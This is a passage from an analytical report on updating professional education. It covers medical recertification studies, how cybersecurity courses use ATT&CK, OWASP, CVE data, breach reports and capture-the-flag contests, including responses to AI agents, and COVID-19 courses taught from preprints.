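The second mechanism is continuing education. To renew without retaking the exam, a CISSP holder must earn 120 credits over three years and a Security+ holder 50, and both pay a fee. An hour of training or conference attendance usually earns one credit. Most holders renew this way, so someone who passed in 2015 may never have been tested on the 2021 or 2024 outline. Their credits show that they spent time on the subject, which is weaker evidence of current knowledge than an exam result.

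### What recertification does for doctors

Doctors have a similar system. The American Board of Internal Medicine gave lifetime certificates to specialists who qualified before 1990, but those who qualified later had to renew every ten years by passing an exam and completing other activities. Since 2022 they have been able to answer 30 questions every three months instead of sitting one long exam. The 1990 cutoff has allowed researchers to study the effect of requiring renewal.

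Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2014) compared older patients of doctors certified in 1989 with those of doctors certified in 1991, before and after the second group had to renew. Hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented grew at about the same rate in both groups. Costs grew more slowly for patients of the doctors who had to renew, by $167 per patient per year, or about 2.5%. The comparison is fairly good because the two groups qualified only two years apart, but it cannot separate the effect of the exam from the effects of everything else the doctors did to renew.

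In the same issue of *JAMA*, Hayes, Jackson and colleagues (2014) compared 105 doctors at four veterans' hospitals on ten measures of care, such as blood pressure control. They found no significant difference between doctors with lifetime certificates and those with time-limited ones. Only 34 of the doctors had lifetime certificates, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

The evidence that recertification improves care is therefore weak, though neither study shows that doctors can stop learning. Most American doctors need continuing education credits to keep their licence whether or not they recertify, so the studies measure what recertification adds to that. A similar study could be done on security certificates, because CompTIA made Security+ expire only for people who earned it from 2011 onwards. It would be hard to find an outcome to measure, though, since a company's defences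 depend on many people and a successful attack can rarely be traced to one employee's knowledge.

### Do standards lag and reward paperwork?

Critics say that curriculum standards fall behind the field and that colleges learn to satisfy the reviewers instead of improving their teaching. Both claims have some support. Kaza and colleagues cite two reviews of cybersecurity programmes worldwide, by Mukherjee and colleagues and by Ismail and colleagues, which found gaps in practical experience and in the human and social side of security. They also cite evidence that degrees differ substantially from what employers want. These reviews do not show that standards caused the gaps, and colleges with no outside standard might do worse.

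The renewal rules are better evidence for the complaint about paperwork. A college has to submit twelve pieces of evidence that its staff took part in the NSA's network (eight meetings and events attended, and four contributions to the programme), compared with six samples of student work. The rules also set out the penalties for a late annual report more precisely than those for an outdated course. Requiring recent syllabuses does not solve this, since a lecturer can put a new date on an old syllabus. Kaza and colleagues raise the same concern about one topic, the ethics of AI, warning that colleges need to go beyond "checkbox compliance" when they teach it.

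Defenders can reply that the standard should change slowly, because it covers the part of a degree that changes least. Most of the 2013 topics on cyber threats are still worth teaching. Colleges can put newer material in electives, which they can change without approval because electives are not matched to knowledge units. The optional list also has a unit for independent study of emerging topics, which can count towards the 14.

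The reply is convincing for a university with active researchers, like the ones who teach the hardware course, but less so for a small college, where one lecturer may teach most of the degree and have no time to design a new elective. Students there are likely to get the slow-changing core and little else, unless the lecturer can borrow a current course from a library like CLARK. For these students, the age of the library's materials matters more than the date of the standard.

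## Current attacks as teaching material in cybersecurity courses

Even a lecturer who teaches most of a degree alone can update parts of it between editions of a standard, using the public lists named in the NSA's unit on cyber threats. The lecturer can keep a topic such as access control and change the attack that illustrates it.

The second lecture of Stony Brook University's *CSE 363* (2026), a course on how attackers work, covers basic security principles and the threat landscape, meaning the attackers, methods and weaknesses that defenders face at a given time. Students read a 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, alongside a 2025 threat report from the EU's cybersecurity agency. The teacher can keep the paper and replace the report every year.

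### Three public catalogues

| Catalogue | What it lists | Current version (November 2026) | New versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATT&CK | Attackers' tactics and techniques | Version 20, 13 October 2026 | Every April and October |
| OWASP Top 10 | The most serious kinds of weakness in web applications | 2025, the eighth edition | Every three to four years |
| CVE list | Known vulnerabilities in particular products | No editions | New entries all the time |

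MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as getting into a network, and a technique is a way of achieving it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the part of version 20 that covers company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 more specific sub-techniques. MITRE also added recent cases, including attacks on American water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

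These updates can make teaching materials outdated even when the attacks have not changed. In April 2026, MITRE split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". An exercise that asked students to file an attack under Defense Evasion then had no correct answer in the current version. Bergeron and Robbins (2025), in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID*, describe the same problem for professional tools, which usually depend on the version that was current when they were built. MITRE's *Version History* links to preserved copies of older versions, so a class can use one of those until the teacher has time to revise the exercise.

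OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has published its Top 10 since 2003. The 2025 edition, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks*, draws on tests of more than 2.8 million applications. The editors measure each weakness by the share of applications that have it at least once, so an application with 4,000 instances counts the same as one with four. They choose eight of the ten categories from these data and two from a survey of practitioners, because it can take years to develop a test for a new weakness and run it at scale. Respondents strongly favoured including failures in the software supply chain, meaning weaknesses that reach a company through code or tools made by others. This category now ranks third even though it rarely appears in the test data.

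The editors also prefer root causes to symptoms, which leaves teachers with less to revise when the list changes. The 2021 list had a separate category for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into making requests on the attacker's behalf. The 2025 edition includes it under broken access control. A lecture organised around access control would have needed only a new heading for that one example.

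The CVE list is much more detailed. Each numbered entry covers one publicly disclosed flaw in a particular product. More than 460 organisations could assign these numbers in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA* (2025). Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* counts 17,004 new entries in October 2026, about 550 a day, up from 4,235 in October 2025.

The rise began around the time Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that the company says can find vulnerabilities on its own. AI probably explains much of the increase, but reporting habits matter too. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) found that entries up to April were 46% above a February forecast, and attributed nearly all of the excess to two organisations that had begun publishing many more. In 2024 the Linux project raised the totals by assigning CVE numbers to thousands of bug fixes. A teacher who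 shows students the graph should explain that it counts published reports and does not measure how insecure software is.

The list grows too fast to teach in full, and the US government can no longer analyse all of it. NIST adds details such as severity scores to the entries in its National Vulnerability Database. It has had a backlog since early 2024, now analyses entries in order of priority, and no longer schedules work on unprocessed entries from before March 2026. Exercises that rely on NIST's analysis may therefore send students to incomplete entries. The list works better as a source of examples, with one well-documented flaw for each type of weakness the course covers.

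### News stories and product reviews

The University of Washington's undergraduate security course has published its assignments for nearly two decades. In 2007 its teacher, Tadayoshi Kohno, started a class blog to develop what he called the security mindset, the habit of asking how someone might abuse a system. The university's *How to think like a security professional* gives the example of an advertisement for an imaginary product, the Miracle Foo. Most people wonder whether to buy it, but a student with the security mindset also wonders how to subvert it.

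Students in the University of Washington's winter 2008 computer security course had to submit one story or thoughtful comment to the course blog every week, and staff could draw midterm questions from it (*UW Computer Security Research and Course Blog*, 2007). A story could cover a current event or review the security of a product.

In a later assignment, the University of Washington's *Homework 1*, students write an article about a current event. They summarise the event, explain why it arose, consider what people could have done differently beforehand, describe the wider ethical or social issues, and propose how the public, companies or lawmakers might respond. They can work in groups of up to three, and each article should avoid repeating an earlier one.

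A security review is longer and doesn't depend on anything having gone wrong. Students choose a new technology, identify possible security and privacy problems, judge how serious they are and discuss how to address them. If someone has already reviewed the product, the next student has to add a new risk, attack or defence. Students on the blog reviewed cars, portable computers and a government coupon scheme for digital television. They also had to sign a code of ethics or get a zero for the course, a sensible requirement in a class that asks people to think like attackers.

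The staff later replaced the blog with a forum because students did not interact enough on the blog. They also reduced the workload to two reviews and two news summaries in a ten-week term (University of Washington, *Discussion Boards*). This is easier to mark than a weekly post and gives students time to choose instructive events.

### From a breach report to a lesson

Early news reports of a breach are often incomplete, so an official investigation usually makes a better basis for a lesson. A good example is the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's online email service, in which hackers linked to China read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that investigated major incidents for the US government, published its report on the intrusion in April 2024.

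The intruders had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's systems used such keys to confirm that a user had logged in. This key was for consumer accounts, but a flaw allowed it to work for the accounts of companies and government departments too. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company still did not know how the hackers got the key.

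The case can teach least privilege, which means giving each person, program or key only the access it needs for its job. The 1975 paper on Stony Brook's reading list is a classic statement of this principle. The case also shows the risk of trusting a supplier, because customers could not inspect how Microsoft protected its keys. A teacher could use the case in a 75-minute class as follows.

Before the class, students read the summary of the board's report and complete the first two of Washington's tasks, what happened and why.

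Students spend the first 15 minutes building a timeline, marking which statements came from Microsoft and which from the board. In September 2023 Microsoft suggested that the key had probably leaked through a file saved when a system crashed. In March 2024 it corrected this, saying it had found no such file containing the key. Students see that a confident first explanation can be wrong, and that a company investigating itself may take months to correct it.

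For the next 25 minutes, students make two lists, one of everything the key could open and one of everything it needed to open. Consumer mail is on both lists, but government mail is only on the first. The teacher introduces the term "least privilege" after students have found the problem it describes.

The class then asks what customers could have done. They could not fix Microsoft's key, but they could monitor their own mailboxes. The US State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid for detailed logs, which many other customers did not have, and had written an alert for unusual access. For the last of Washington's tasks, students can debate whether a supplier should charge extra for the records a customer needs to detect a breach.

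For the next 25 minutes, students apply the principles to a different case, in which a small clinic has given its payroll company an account that can read every staff and patient file. They propose the narrowest access that would still let the company pay the staff, then explain how the clinic would notice if someone misused the account. The teacher marks how they apply the principles, not what they remember about Microsoft. Students compare answers in the final ten minutes.

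Students can do all of this without reproducing the attack. Next year the teacher can replace the email case and keep the two lists, the definition and the clinic. The new case needs a finished investigation and an obvious example of excessive access. Finding one may now be harder because the US government dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

### Contests and what they measure

In a capture-the-flag contest, players solve security puzzles on systems built for the purpose. Each solution reveals a "flag", a short piece of text that proves the player succeeded. In the Jeopardy format, players choose independent puzzles worth different numbers of points. In the attack-and-defence format, teams attack each other's systems while protecting their own. Organisers can respond to a new kind of weakness by writing one new puzzle. Students can take part without enrolling in a security course,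 so the contests can reach those who never take one. *CTF for education* (2026) reports that nearly half of computer science students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison graduate without taking a security course.

Teachers also set capture the flag contests as homework, since a computer can mark the answers instantly. Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang (2020), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses*, studied an introductory course in Singapore where two such assignments made up 25% of the grade. For the 37 of 120 students in the study, total contest scores, including bonus puzzles, had a correlation of 0.50 with marks for the rest of the course. Without the bonus puzzles, the correlation was 0.31, partly because at least half the students got full marks on the ordinary puzzles.

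Students who did well in the contest tended to do well in the course, but these correlations don't show that the contest taught them anything, because good students would probably do well at both.

The researchers also found signs of cheating. In eight cases, a student submitted the correct flag for one puzzle as the answer to another. Two of those flags came from puzzles that the students had not yet unlocked, so they had almost certainly got them from someone else. Giving every player a different version of a puzzle does not fully prevent cheating. In an earlier trial of that approach, 14% of teams still submitted at least one shared flag.

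Vykopal and colleagues describe two other small studies. In one, ten students took surveys before and after a two-week contest. They enjoyed the contest and developed stronger practical skills. The other found that students' flags closely matched their marks for written answers on the same puzzles, so flags can be a fair way to mark work that students do themselves. Neither study compared its students with others taught in another way.

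Beginners often need more help than contests provide. Most puzzles in the Singapore course came with free hints, but for 12 of the 19 puzzles the researchers analysed, the typical student took more than an hour to find the answer after seeing a hint, and sometimes more than a day. The researchers recommend testing hints beforehand, labelling what each one covers and having spares ready. They also wrote software that unlocks puzzles in order of difficulty.

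There is even less evidence on weekly breach discussions and security reviews, which no trials seem to have compared with ordinary teaching. The case for them depends on teachers' experience and on rather weak evidence from medicine that teaching through real cases works better. A useful trial would assign some discussion groups to news cases and others to conventional exercises that teach the same principle, then ask everyone to assess an unfamiliar system a few months later.

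### News and the fundamentals

The main objection to teaching current attacks is that it takes time from cryptography and from how programs use memory. News coverage is also a poor guide to importance, since journalists prefer large and unusual attacks to the common mistakes that most programmers will have to fix.

Teachers have mostly responded to this by limiting how much work on the news counts toward the grade. In winter 2009 the University of Washington gave blog posts 15% of the grade, compared with 45% for labs and 25% for the final exam. Students wrote the posts outside lectures, so the assignment took up little teaching time. Kohno wanted them to think about security while reading the newspaper or talking with friends.

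His other answer was that the news assignments taught the most lasting part of the course, the security mindset. He expected some of his technical topics to be out of date within ten years, but thought students could apply the mindset to new technology for the rest of their lives. University of Washington's *General information* still lists the security mindset first among the course's topics in autumn 2026. But nobody has measured whether the mindset lasts, and much of the older technical material has also held up. Stony Brook's April 2026 lecture on exploiting vulnerabilities, for example, included an analysis of the 1988 internet worm.

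A teacher can also leave news out. Arizona State University's *Syllabus* (2026) covers eight areas, including web security, cryptography and reverse engineering, and gives no credit for following current events. This is reasonable for an introductory course, where students may not know enough to understand why a breach happened. One or two well-chosen cases a term would probably give them most of the benefit of following the news and take little time from other topics.

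### How teachers responded to AI in 2025 and 2026

AI systems have weakened the assumption behind contest homework that a student who submits a flag has solved the puzzle. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, called Jeopardy contests "a solved game" for well-designed AI agents, systems that use tools and carry out many steps on their own. In a contest with 163 teams, the agent they tested captured 19 of 20 flags in three hours. Their company makes the agent, so they had reason to stress its successes. They recommended moving to attack-and-defence contests, where they thought humans still had an advantage "for now". Models improved quickly in 2026, so teachers should not count on that advantage lasting.

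*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared AI agents with teams of people using AI. On the hardest of three puzzles, one of these teams solved the whole first part and got much further than any agent working alone. Another team made no more progress than the agents. Results from so few teams show only that human knowledge can make a difference, and that adding a person to an AI system does not guarantee a better result.

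Some teachers now ask students to show how they reached an answer. In autumn 2026, an Arizona State University course requires students to record themselves solving assigned puzzles again and explaining their reasoning. They get 90 minutes for three puzzles chosen at random from that module's assignments, with no AI, notes or earlier solutions. They lose no points for struggling if they explain what they are trying and eventually find the flag. The recordings are worth 30 of each module's 105 points, and a supervised quiz is worth another 25. The course staff link the recordings to rapid changes in what AI tools can do.

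Arizona State still allows AI for learning. It provides a tutor based on GPT-5.6 that has access to the puzzle a student is working on, and staff can monitor how students use it. Students may ask other AI tools to explain a concept but not to suggest the next step in a puzzle.

The University of Washington is stricter. It discourages AI tools altogether and bans them for assignments, warning that they are often wrong about subtle security questions. Its *Syllabus and Policies* includes an oral exam on one randomly chosen lab, worth 5% of the grade. The largest lab, worth 21%, asks students to find the root cause of a weakness and fix it. The staff do not say that AI prompted either choice, but an oral exam makes it harder for students to submit work they do not understand. George Washington University's *CSCI 4907/6545 Software Security* also bans AI-generated assignments and lets the teacher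 question students about what they submit.

*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes an international student contest built around language models. Teams must submit their conversations with a model or a full record of their agent's actions, and the organisers check that each flag follows from those steps. A correct flag that appears without explanation scores nothing. Between 2024 and 2025, the organisers cut the weight of solved puzzles from 50% to 30% and raised the weight of creativity, which covers how well a team designed its prompts and agents, from 30% to 50%.

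This scoring system suits a contest about building AI agents, but it would be less useful in an introductory course. A team can build an effective agent without understanding the weaknesses it finds. Xi and colleagues found that agents working alone or with some human help solved more of the puzzles that required repeated testing than people directing a chatbot did. A high score may therefore reflect the software's ability more than the student's.

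Course content is changing to cover AI too. Stony Brook devoted a lecture to large language models in April 2026, and the NCAE-C Curriculum Task Force has funded teaching materials on using AI for security and on securing AI systems. The large number of CVE entries suggests that courses should also teach students to judge which weaknesses matter and repair them. Defenders will need more people with these skills if AI makes weaknesses easier to find, and Washington's root-cause lab is good preparation for this work.

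It is less clear whether beginners learn more with AI. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes how someone with no experience of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses) used an AI framework to take part in contests. The researchers report that it helped the learner get started and choose strategies faster, but a learner who performs well with an assistant may not be able to work without one. Arizona State's recordings could help answer this question, because staff could compare how well students solve the same puzzles with the AI tutor and then without it.

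## COVID-19 courses taught from preprints

In March 2020 medical teachers had to explain COVID-19 while most of the research on it was only weeks old, whereas cybersecurity teachers can wait for the official report on a breach before they build a lesson on it. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 16,000 articles on COVID-19 appeared in the first four months, of which more than 6,000 were preprints.

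Schools also had to replace their teaching on the wards. In mid-March the Association of American Medical Colleges advised its members to suspend clinical rotations, the placements in which senior students learn by helping to care for patients. Students went home with little to do, while many lecturers who would normally write a new course were busy with patients. Final-year students expected to qualify and encounter the disease at work within weeks.

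### Who wrote the courses

At Harvard, students wrote the material themselves. According to Harvard Medical School's *A COVID-19 Curriculum*, 25 to 30 of them divided up the topics and drafted the material in a shared online document within five days. The draft grew into seven modules, on subjects from the biology of the virus to medical ethics, and within a month about 60 students were working on it.

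The University of Michigan's course began with one student's outline. She took it to an open meeting of 84 students and staff, and then she and 15 other students wrote a 40-hour online course in five modules. It opened on 13 April, 17 days after the first outline, and the school required all 371 of its second- and third-year clinical students to complete it. At Indiana University, students designed a two-week course as part of a class on curriculum design, and all 724 third- and fourth-year students had to take it in May.

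At other schools, lecturers wrote the courses. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences (UAMS) sent its students home on 12 March, the day after the state reported its first case, and five staff members had a course ready in about three weeks. Lesson details could change until the last second, according to UAMS's *COVID-19 Course for Medical Students Published for International Audience* (2020). Curriculum leaders at Vanderbilt designed and launched a pandemic course in two weeks, and students could earn some of its clinical credit through volunteer work, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *School of Medicine quickly designs new teaching strategies* (2020).

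A four-week remote course called COVID-19 Exploration in Real Time went further in treating teachers as fellow learners. It brought together medical students from every year, graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty. The organisers told participants that the evidence was thin and changing. They hoped that exploring the uncertainty together would prepare students for medicine, where doctors often have to act without being sure.

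Manitoba's medical school put its clinical students into teams instead of writing a course for them. The teams answered doctors' questions about COVID-19 in a weekly newsletter (Boodman, Lee and Bullard, 2020, *Idle medical students review emerging COVID-19 research*).

| Place | Main authors | Time to prepare | Who used it | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Students | Five days to a first draft | Anyone online | Counts of users and schools |
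| Michigan | Students | 17 days | 371 students, required | Survey after the course |
| Indiana | Students | Ready for May 2020 | 724 students, required | Self-ratings before and after |
| Arkansas | Lecturers | About three weeks | Third- and fourth-year students | Survey |
| Manitoba | Students, with librarians and specialists in training | A new issue every week | Thousands of health workers | Organisers' observations |

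These schools worked far faster than the Austrian universities, largely because the suspended rotations had left the timetable empty and no department had to give up hours. The Michigan students noted that most of their other commitments had stopped too, leaving them free to work on the project. In an ordinary year a school would again face disputes over hours, so their speed in 2020 is weak evidence that schools could normally revise this fast.

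### How they chose and checked the material

The Michigan team cited peer-reviewed articles when they could find them. Because there were few, they also used news sites and social media, where doctors were sharing what they saw on the wards. Twenty-five specialists, including epidemiologists, ethicists, librarians and emergency doctors, then reviewed the text in several rounds. They checked the unconventional sources and suggested better ones where necessary.

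The last of the five modules taught students to find and verify evidence during a pandemic. Each student made a one-page infographic with citations, and lecturers gave individual feedback on it. The organisers later advised other schools to consider using preprints and social media, partly because students learn from judging whether such sources are legitimate. That argument depends on the feedback, because students who read unreviewed papers without it may believe them.

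Harvard's students reviewed one another's drafts before passing them to faculty experts. Indiana's organisers accepted that students lack the clinical experience to write a full course alone, so experts reviewed all the material and clinicians and lecturers led every live session. At all three schools, lecturers didn't have to draft the material that students wrote, but they still had to check it.

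The experts also knew less about the subject than usual. Wolfram Goessling, the professor who mentored the Harvard group, said that the gap in knowledge between learners and teachers was "almost nonexistent". Penn Medicine's *Medical students get a crash course in coronavirus* makes a similar point about Penn's course. A lecturer reviewing a module on heart failure can compare it with decades of trials. A lecturer reviewing a COVID-19 module in April 2020 could notice a misread study or add what they had seen on the wards, but often couldn't know whether a new claim would hold up.

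Manitoba had the most thorough procedure. Doctors sent in questions and a faculty lead picked the urgent ones. Each team took four questions on one subject, such as diagnosis, treatment or public health, and each medical student answered one. Librarians helped with the search so that students did not miss recent papers. Each team met by video twice a week to discuss the quality, relevance and limits of what it had found. The students wrote up the answers, doctors training in infectious diseases edited them, and the faculty lead read everything before it went out.

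This closely follows the steps of evidence-based medicine, from asking a question to giving the answer to the doctor who will apply it. It took a lot of supervision at first. Some students missed deadlines or resisted the required format, and the specialists in training had to work with them one to one. Supervisors could be less involved as the weeks passed.

An elective at Texas Tech's medical school in El Paso also centred on critical appraisal. Final-year students evaluated the latest literature and then presented an online seminar to other students and staff. Organisers of these courses rarely reported how much of the reading had not been peer reviewed, so the courses are hard to compare on that point.

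### Keeping up while the course ran

UAMS built its course "on a rolling basis", said Martin Cannon, one of its leaders. He said the team did not necessarily know what it would be doing 48 hours ahead. Harvard's students updated their modules weekly and invited corrections from readers.

Penn ran its course as four separate two-week sessions between April and June, so the teachers could revise it between groups. They needed to, since one student recalled that the teaching on hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were then trying against COVID-19, had reversed within a week. Michigan gave its students eight weeks to finish at their own pace, which gave those under strain more flexibility. But a student who finished in June could have been reading text that other students wrote in early April, unless those students had since revised it.

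Fast updating would have mattered most for drugs, where NICE's advice also changed quickly. A module on how epidemiologists measure the spread of a disease could have stayed almost unchanged. So a small team could have spent most of its updating time on the treatment pages and reviewed the rest occasionally.

### What the evaluations measured

Indiana's evaluation is one of the larger ones. Students rated themselves from 1 to 5 on 17 statements before and after the course, and the organisers could match both sets of answers for 645 of the 724 students.

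| Self-rating (out of 5) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 3.03 | 4.04 |
| Skills | 3.59 | 4.14 |
| Abilities | 3.03 | 4.05 |

The organisers concluded that meaningful learning had taken place, but the ratings can't support that because they measure confidence. The organisers themselves cited advice against using such ratings to measure gains in knowledge. Every student took the course, so there was no comparison group. In May 2020 medical students were hearing about COVID-19 every day, and many would have felt better informed by the end of the month without the course.

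At Michigan, 265 students (71%) allowed the organisers to use their survey answers. Averaged over ten questions about knowledge and preparedness, 68% agreed that they had improved. Agreement was highest for understanding pandemic terminology (79%) and lowest for feeling ready to work as a junior doctor during a future pandemic (52%). The content was relevant to every medical student, according to 93%. The organisers measured only students' reactions because they had 17 days and preferred to spend them on the course.

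Other schools relied on similar evidence. In autumn 2020 Baylor College of Medicine ran a seminar series for students who had not yet started clinical work. *Medical Student Engagement with the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Cummins, Naeger and Kulkarni, 2021) reports how those students rated their understanding and sense of involvement at the end. When a course is optional, participation can be slightly more informative than ratings. *Global health on the front lines*, an article on an elective that combined study with volunteer service, reports that nearly half of all third-year students joined and that they wrote more on the discussion boards than the course required. This shows that students wanted the teaching, but not how much they learned.

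*An Effective COVID-19 Medical Student Elective* (Sudario, Wiechmann and colleagues, 2022) describes an exception, a two-week pilot at the University of California, Irvine, that assessed students' knowledge and behaviour as well as their reactions. The students debated on discussion boards, worked through simulations and wrote arguments from evidence, so the teachers could see their reasoning. Stojan and her co-authors systematically reviewed medical schools' move to online teaching during 2020 and found an urgent need for better study designs and evaluation tools.

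People who had two weeks to build a course could not fairly be expected to run a randomised trial, but they could have given students a short quiz on one unfamiliar preprint before and after the course. This would have taken little time and measured the skill the students most needed.

### What students would have found on a preprint server

*Who's Guarding the Gate?* (Anderson and Ledford, 2021) shows roughly what a student searching for treatments would have found. It examined all 39 infectious-disease preprints on hydroxychloroquine or the antiviral drug remdesivir that appeared on medRxiv, the main preprint server for medicine, between 15 February and 22 May 2020. When the study ended, authors had withdrawn two, journals had published five, and the other 32 existed only as preprints.

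Two of the 39 papers reported trials of whether a drug worked, and 15 looked back through patients' records. In studies of records, doctors have usually chosen who got the drug, and they may have given it to the sickest patients or withheld it from the frailest. A student who had learned to check first whether treatment was assigned at random could have set most of the papers aside as weak evidence, whether or not a journal had reviewed them.

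The results also conflicted. Of the 27 papers on hydroxychloroquine alone, 14 reported that it did not work and seven that it did. The others were withdrawn or inconclusive. Students who read only one or two could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion, so a teacher would have done better to assign several and ask why the results differed.

Anderson and Ledford highlight that the withdrawn papers averaged 8,584 tweets each, against 693 for papers that stayed on the server. The 8,584 average comes from only two papers, and some of the tweets may have been criticism. The five papers that reached journals had more views on average than the withdrawn ones and far more news coverage (154 stories each, against 5.5).

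Teachers who kept to official sources would still have encountered preprints. When the US Food and Drug Administration ended its emergency authorisation of hydroxychloroquine in June 2020, five of the eight articles it cited as questioning the drug were medRxiv preprints. That month, PubMed began including COVID-19 preprints in its search results. Anderson and Ledford conclude that teachers of evidence-based medicine, who have long assumed that the literature is peer-reviewed, need to change how they teach.

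### How often preprints changed before publication

Researchers tested preprints several times during the pandemic by comparing them with the versions that journals later published, and reached quite different figures.

Brierley and colleagues studied 184 papers that appeared first as preprints and then in journals by the end of April 2020. Four people compared the two versions of each abstract. A main conclusion had changed substantially in 17.2% of the COVID-19 papers and 7.2% of the others. Only one of the 184 papers contradicted its preprint. More often, authors added a finding or made a claim slightly stronger or weaker.

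Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints*, looked at studies of prevention and treatment up to August 2020. Of the 139 with more than one version, 33 (24%) changed the conclusion in the abstract, which meant that it moved between positive, neutral and negative, or that it began or stopped expressing uncertainty. In 29 studies (21%) an important result changed, meaning that an estimate moved by at least 10% or crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

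Later comparisons of randomised trials found much less change. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* covers 152 trials that researchers posted as preprints in 2021. Journals had published 119 of them, and although 65 differed from the preprint in their outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions, the main conclusion changed in only two. Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles*, compared 109 drug trials up to July 2022. They found no change in any overall conclusion, though nine trials had small changes in an estimate and in one the direction of an effect reversed.

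| Comparison | Studies compared | Conclusion changed |
|---|---|---|
| Brierley and colleagues | 184 papers of all kinds, to April 2020 | 17.2% (COVID-19), 7.2% (other subjects) |
| Oikonomidi and colleagues | 139 studies of prevention and treatment, to August 2020 | 24% |
| *Comparison of Preprint Postings* | 119 randomised trials with preprints from 2021 | 2% |
| Davidson and colleagues | 109 randomised drug trials, to July 2022 | 0% |

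The type of study probably explains much of the gap. Researchers have to plan a randomised trial in advance, and 76% of the trials in Davidson's sample were registered before they began, which leaves less room to reinterpret the results. The definitions of change also differ, since Oikonomidi and colleagues could count a preprint as changed if it only became more cautious. Davidson's team also left out 13 trials whose preprint gave interim results and whose article gave final ones. That was reasonable for a study of reporting, but the numbers in those preprints did change, and a student reading one in 2020 would have had only the interim results.

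The early figures are the relevant ones for a course taught in spring 2020. If a teacher had assigned 20 preprints like those that Brierley and colleagues studied, three or four would have had a substantially different conclusion by the time a journal published them. The number for an actual reading list could have been higher or lower, because the study's sample contained only papers that journals had accepted quickly. By the end of April, journals had published 4% of the COVID-19 preprints.

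All four comparisons leave out preprints that were never published, because there is no article to compare them with. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that journals eventually publish 58% of preprints. They found that the unpublished trials resembled the published ones in basic characteristics, but the worst preprints may be among those that never reach a journal. Studies of this kind would miss a fraudulent preprint that its server had withdrawn.

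A more basic problem with the later figures is that a preprint can match its published article perfectly and still be wrong. Davidson's team judged that 80% of the trials raised some concerns about bias and that only 12% had a low risk of it. Peer reviewers can ask authors to tone down a claim, but they cannot fix a trial that enrolled too few patients or did not randomise them. Students can therefore judge a paper better by its design than by whether a journal has accepted it.

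A reading list should record which version of a preprint students are to read, because authors had posted more than one version of 27% of the preprints that Oikonomidi and colleagues followed, in one case six. In Davidson's sample the median time from preprint to article was 121 days, so a two-week course would usually finish before the reviewed version appeared. A teacher repeating the course a year later could assign both the preprint and the article and have students explain the differences, which takes little effort and shows them something of what review changes. Students can seldom read the reviews themselves, because journals had published them for only 3.4% of the COVID-19 papers in Brierley's sample.

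### The ivermectin preprint

In 2021 a preprint on ivermectin, a drug against parasites, showed how much an assignment can achieve and that ordinary appraisal can miss problems. The preprint, by Elgazzar and colleagues in Egypt, described one of the largest trials of ivermectin against COVID-19 at the time and reported that the drug cut deaths by more than 90%. According to *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*, the preprint contributed more hospital patients than any other study to a prominent review that favoured the drug.

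Press reports credited Jack Lawrence, a master's student in London, with discovering the preprint's faults after his lecturer assigned it to him. He noticed copied text and then found impossible entries in the patient data. Research Square, the server that hosted the preprint, withdrew it on 14 July 2021. The published *Correction* to a review by Cruciani and colleagues quotes the server's reason, "evidence of both plagiarism and anomalies in the dataset". (*Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19* dates the withdrawal to 15 July.) That reason fits the faults described in the press, but the story of the assignment rests on the press reports.

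Cruciani and colleagues had included the preprint in their own review, which they submitted in August without knowing about the withdrawal. They had assessed every study with a standard checklist for bias and rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. Their appraisal worked in the sense that they did not claim much for the drug. But reviewers use this kind of checklist to judge how researchers ran a trial, and they assume that the patients and numbers are real. Lawrence had to examine the preprint's text and data to find out that he couldn't trust them.

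He and several colleagues later published an argument about this. As *Translational stewardship in pandemic therapeutics* summarises it, the episode showed the risk of combining trials using only their summary figures when some of the trials may be unreliable. A reviewer who works from a table of deaths in each group cannot spot a duplicated patient.

The team behind the favourable review reported that its results hardly changed without the bad trial, but the team had also added data from three more studies without saying so. The evidence on prevention was no better. In the withdrawn preprint, 2 of 100 people on ivermectin caught COVID-19, compared with 10 of 100 without it. *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19* combines that study with three others, two at high risk of bias and one with some concerns about bias.

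Peer review would not necessarily have caught the problem. In October 2021 the journal *Viruses* retracted an ivermectin trial from Lebanon that it had published earlier that year (Samaha, Mouawia and colleagues, 2021, *Retraction*). A rule limiting students to journal articles would not have excluded that trial before its retraction.

Not every class will find a fraud. Many experienced reviewers had read the Egyptian preprint and included it in their reviews. The student also needed access to the patient data, which few authors provide. Of the 556 studies that Oikonomidi and colleagues examined, 19% had a public dataset, and another 33% came with an offer to share the data on request. Where data are available, students can check whether dates are possible, whether patients appear twice and whether the totals match the paper. Without data, they can still check whether the numbers in the abstract,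 text and tables agree. These checks don't require much statistics, and the usual appraisal checklists leave them out.

### Trainees who reviewed in public

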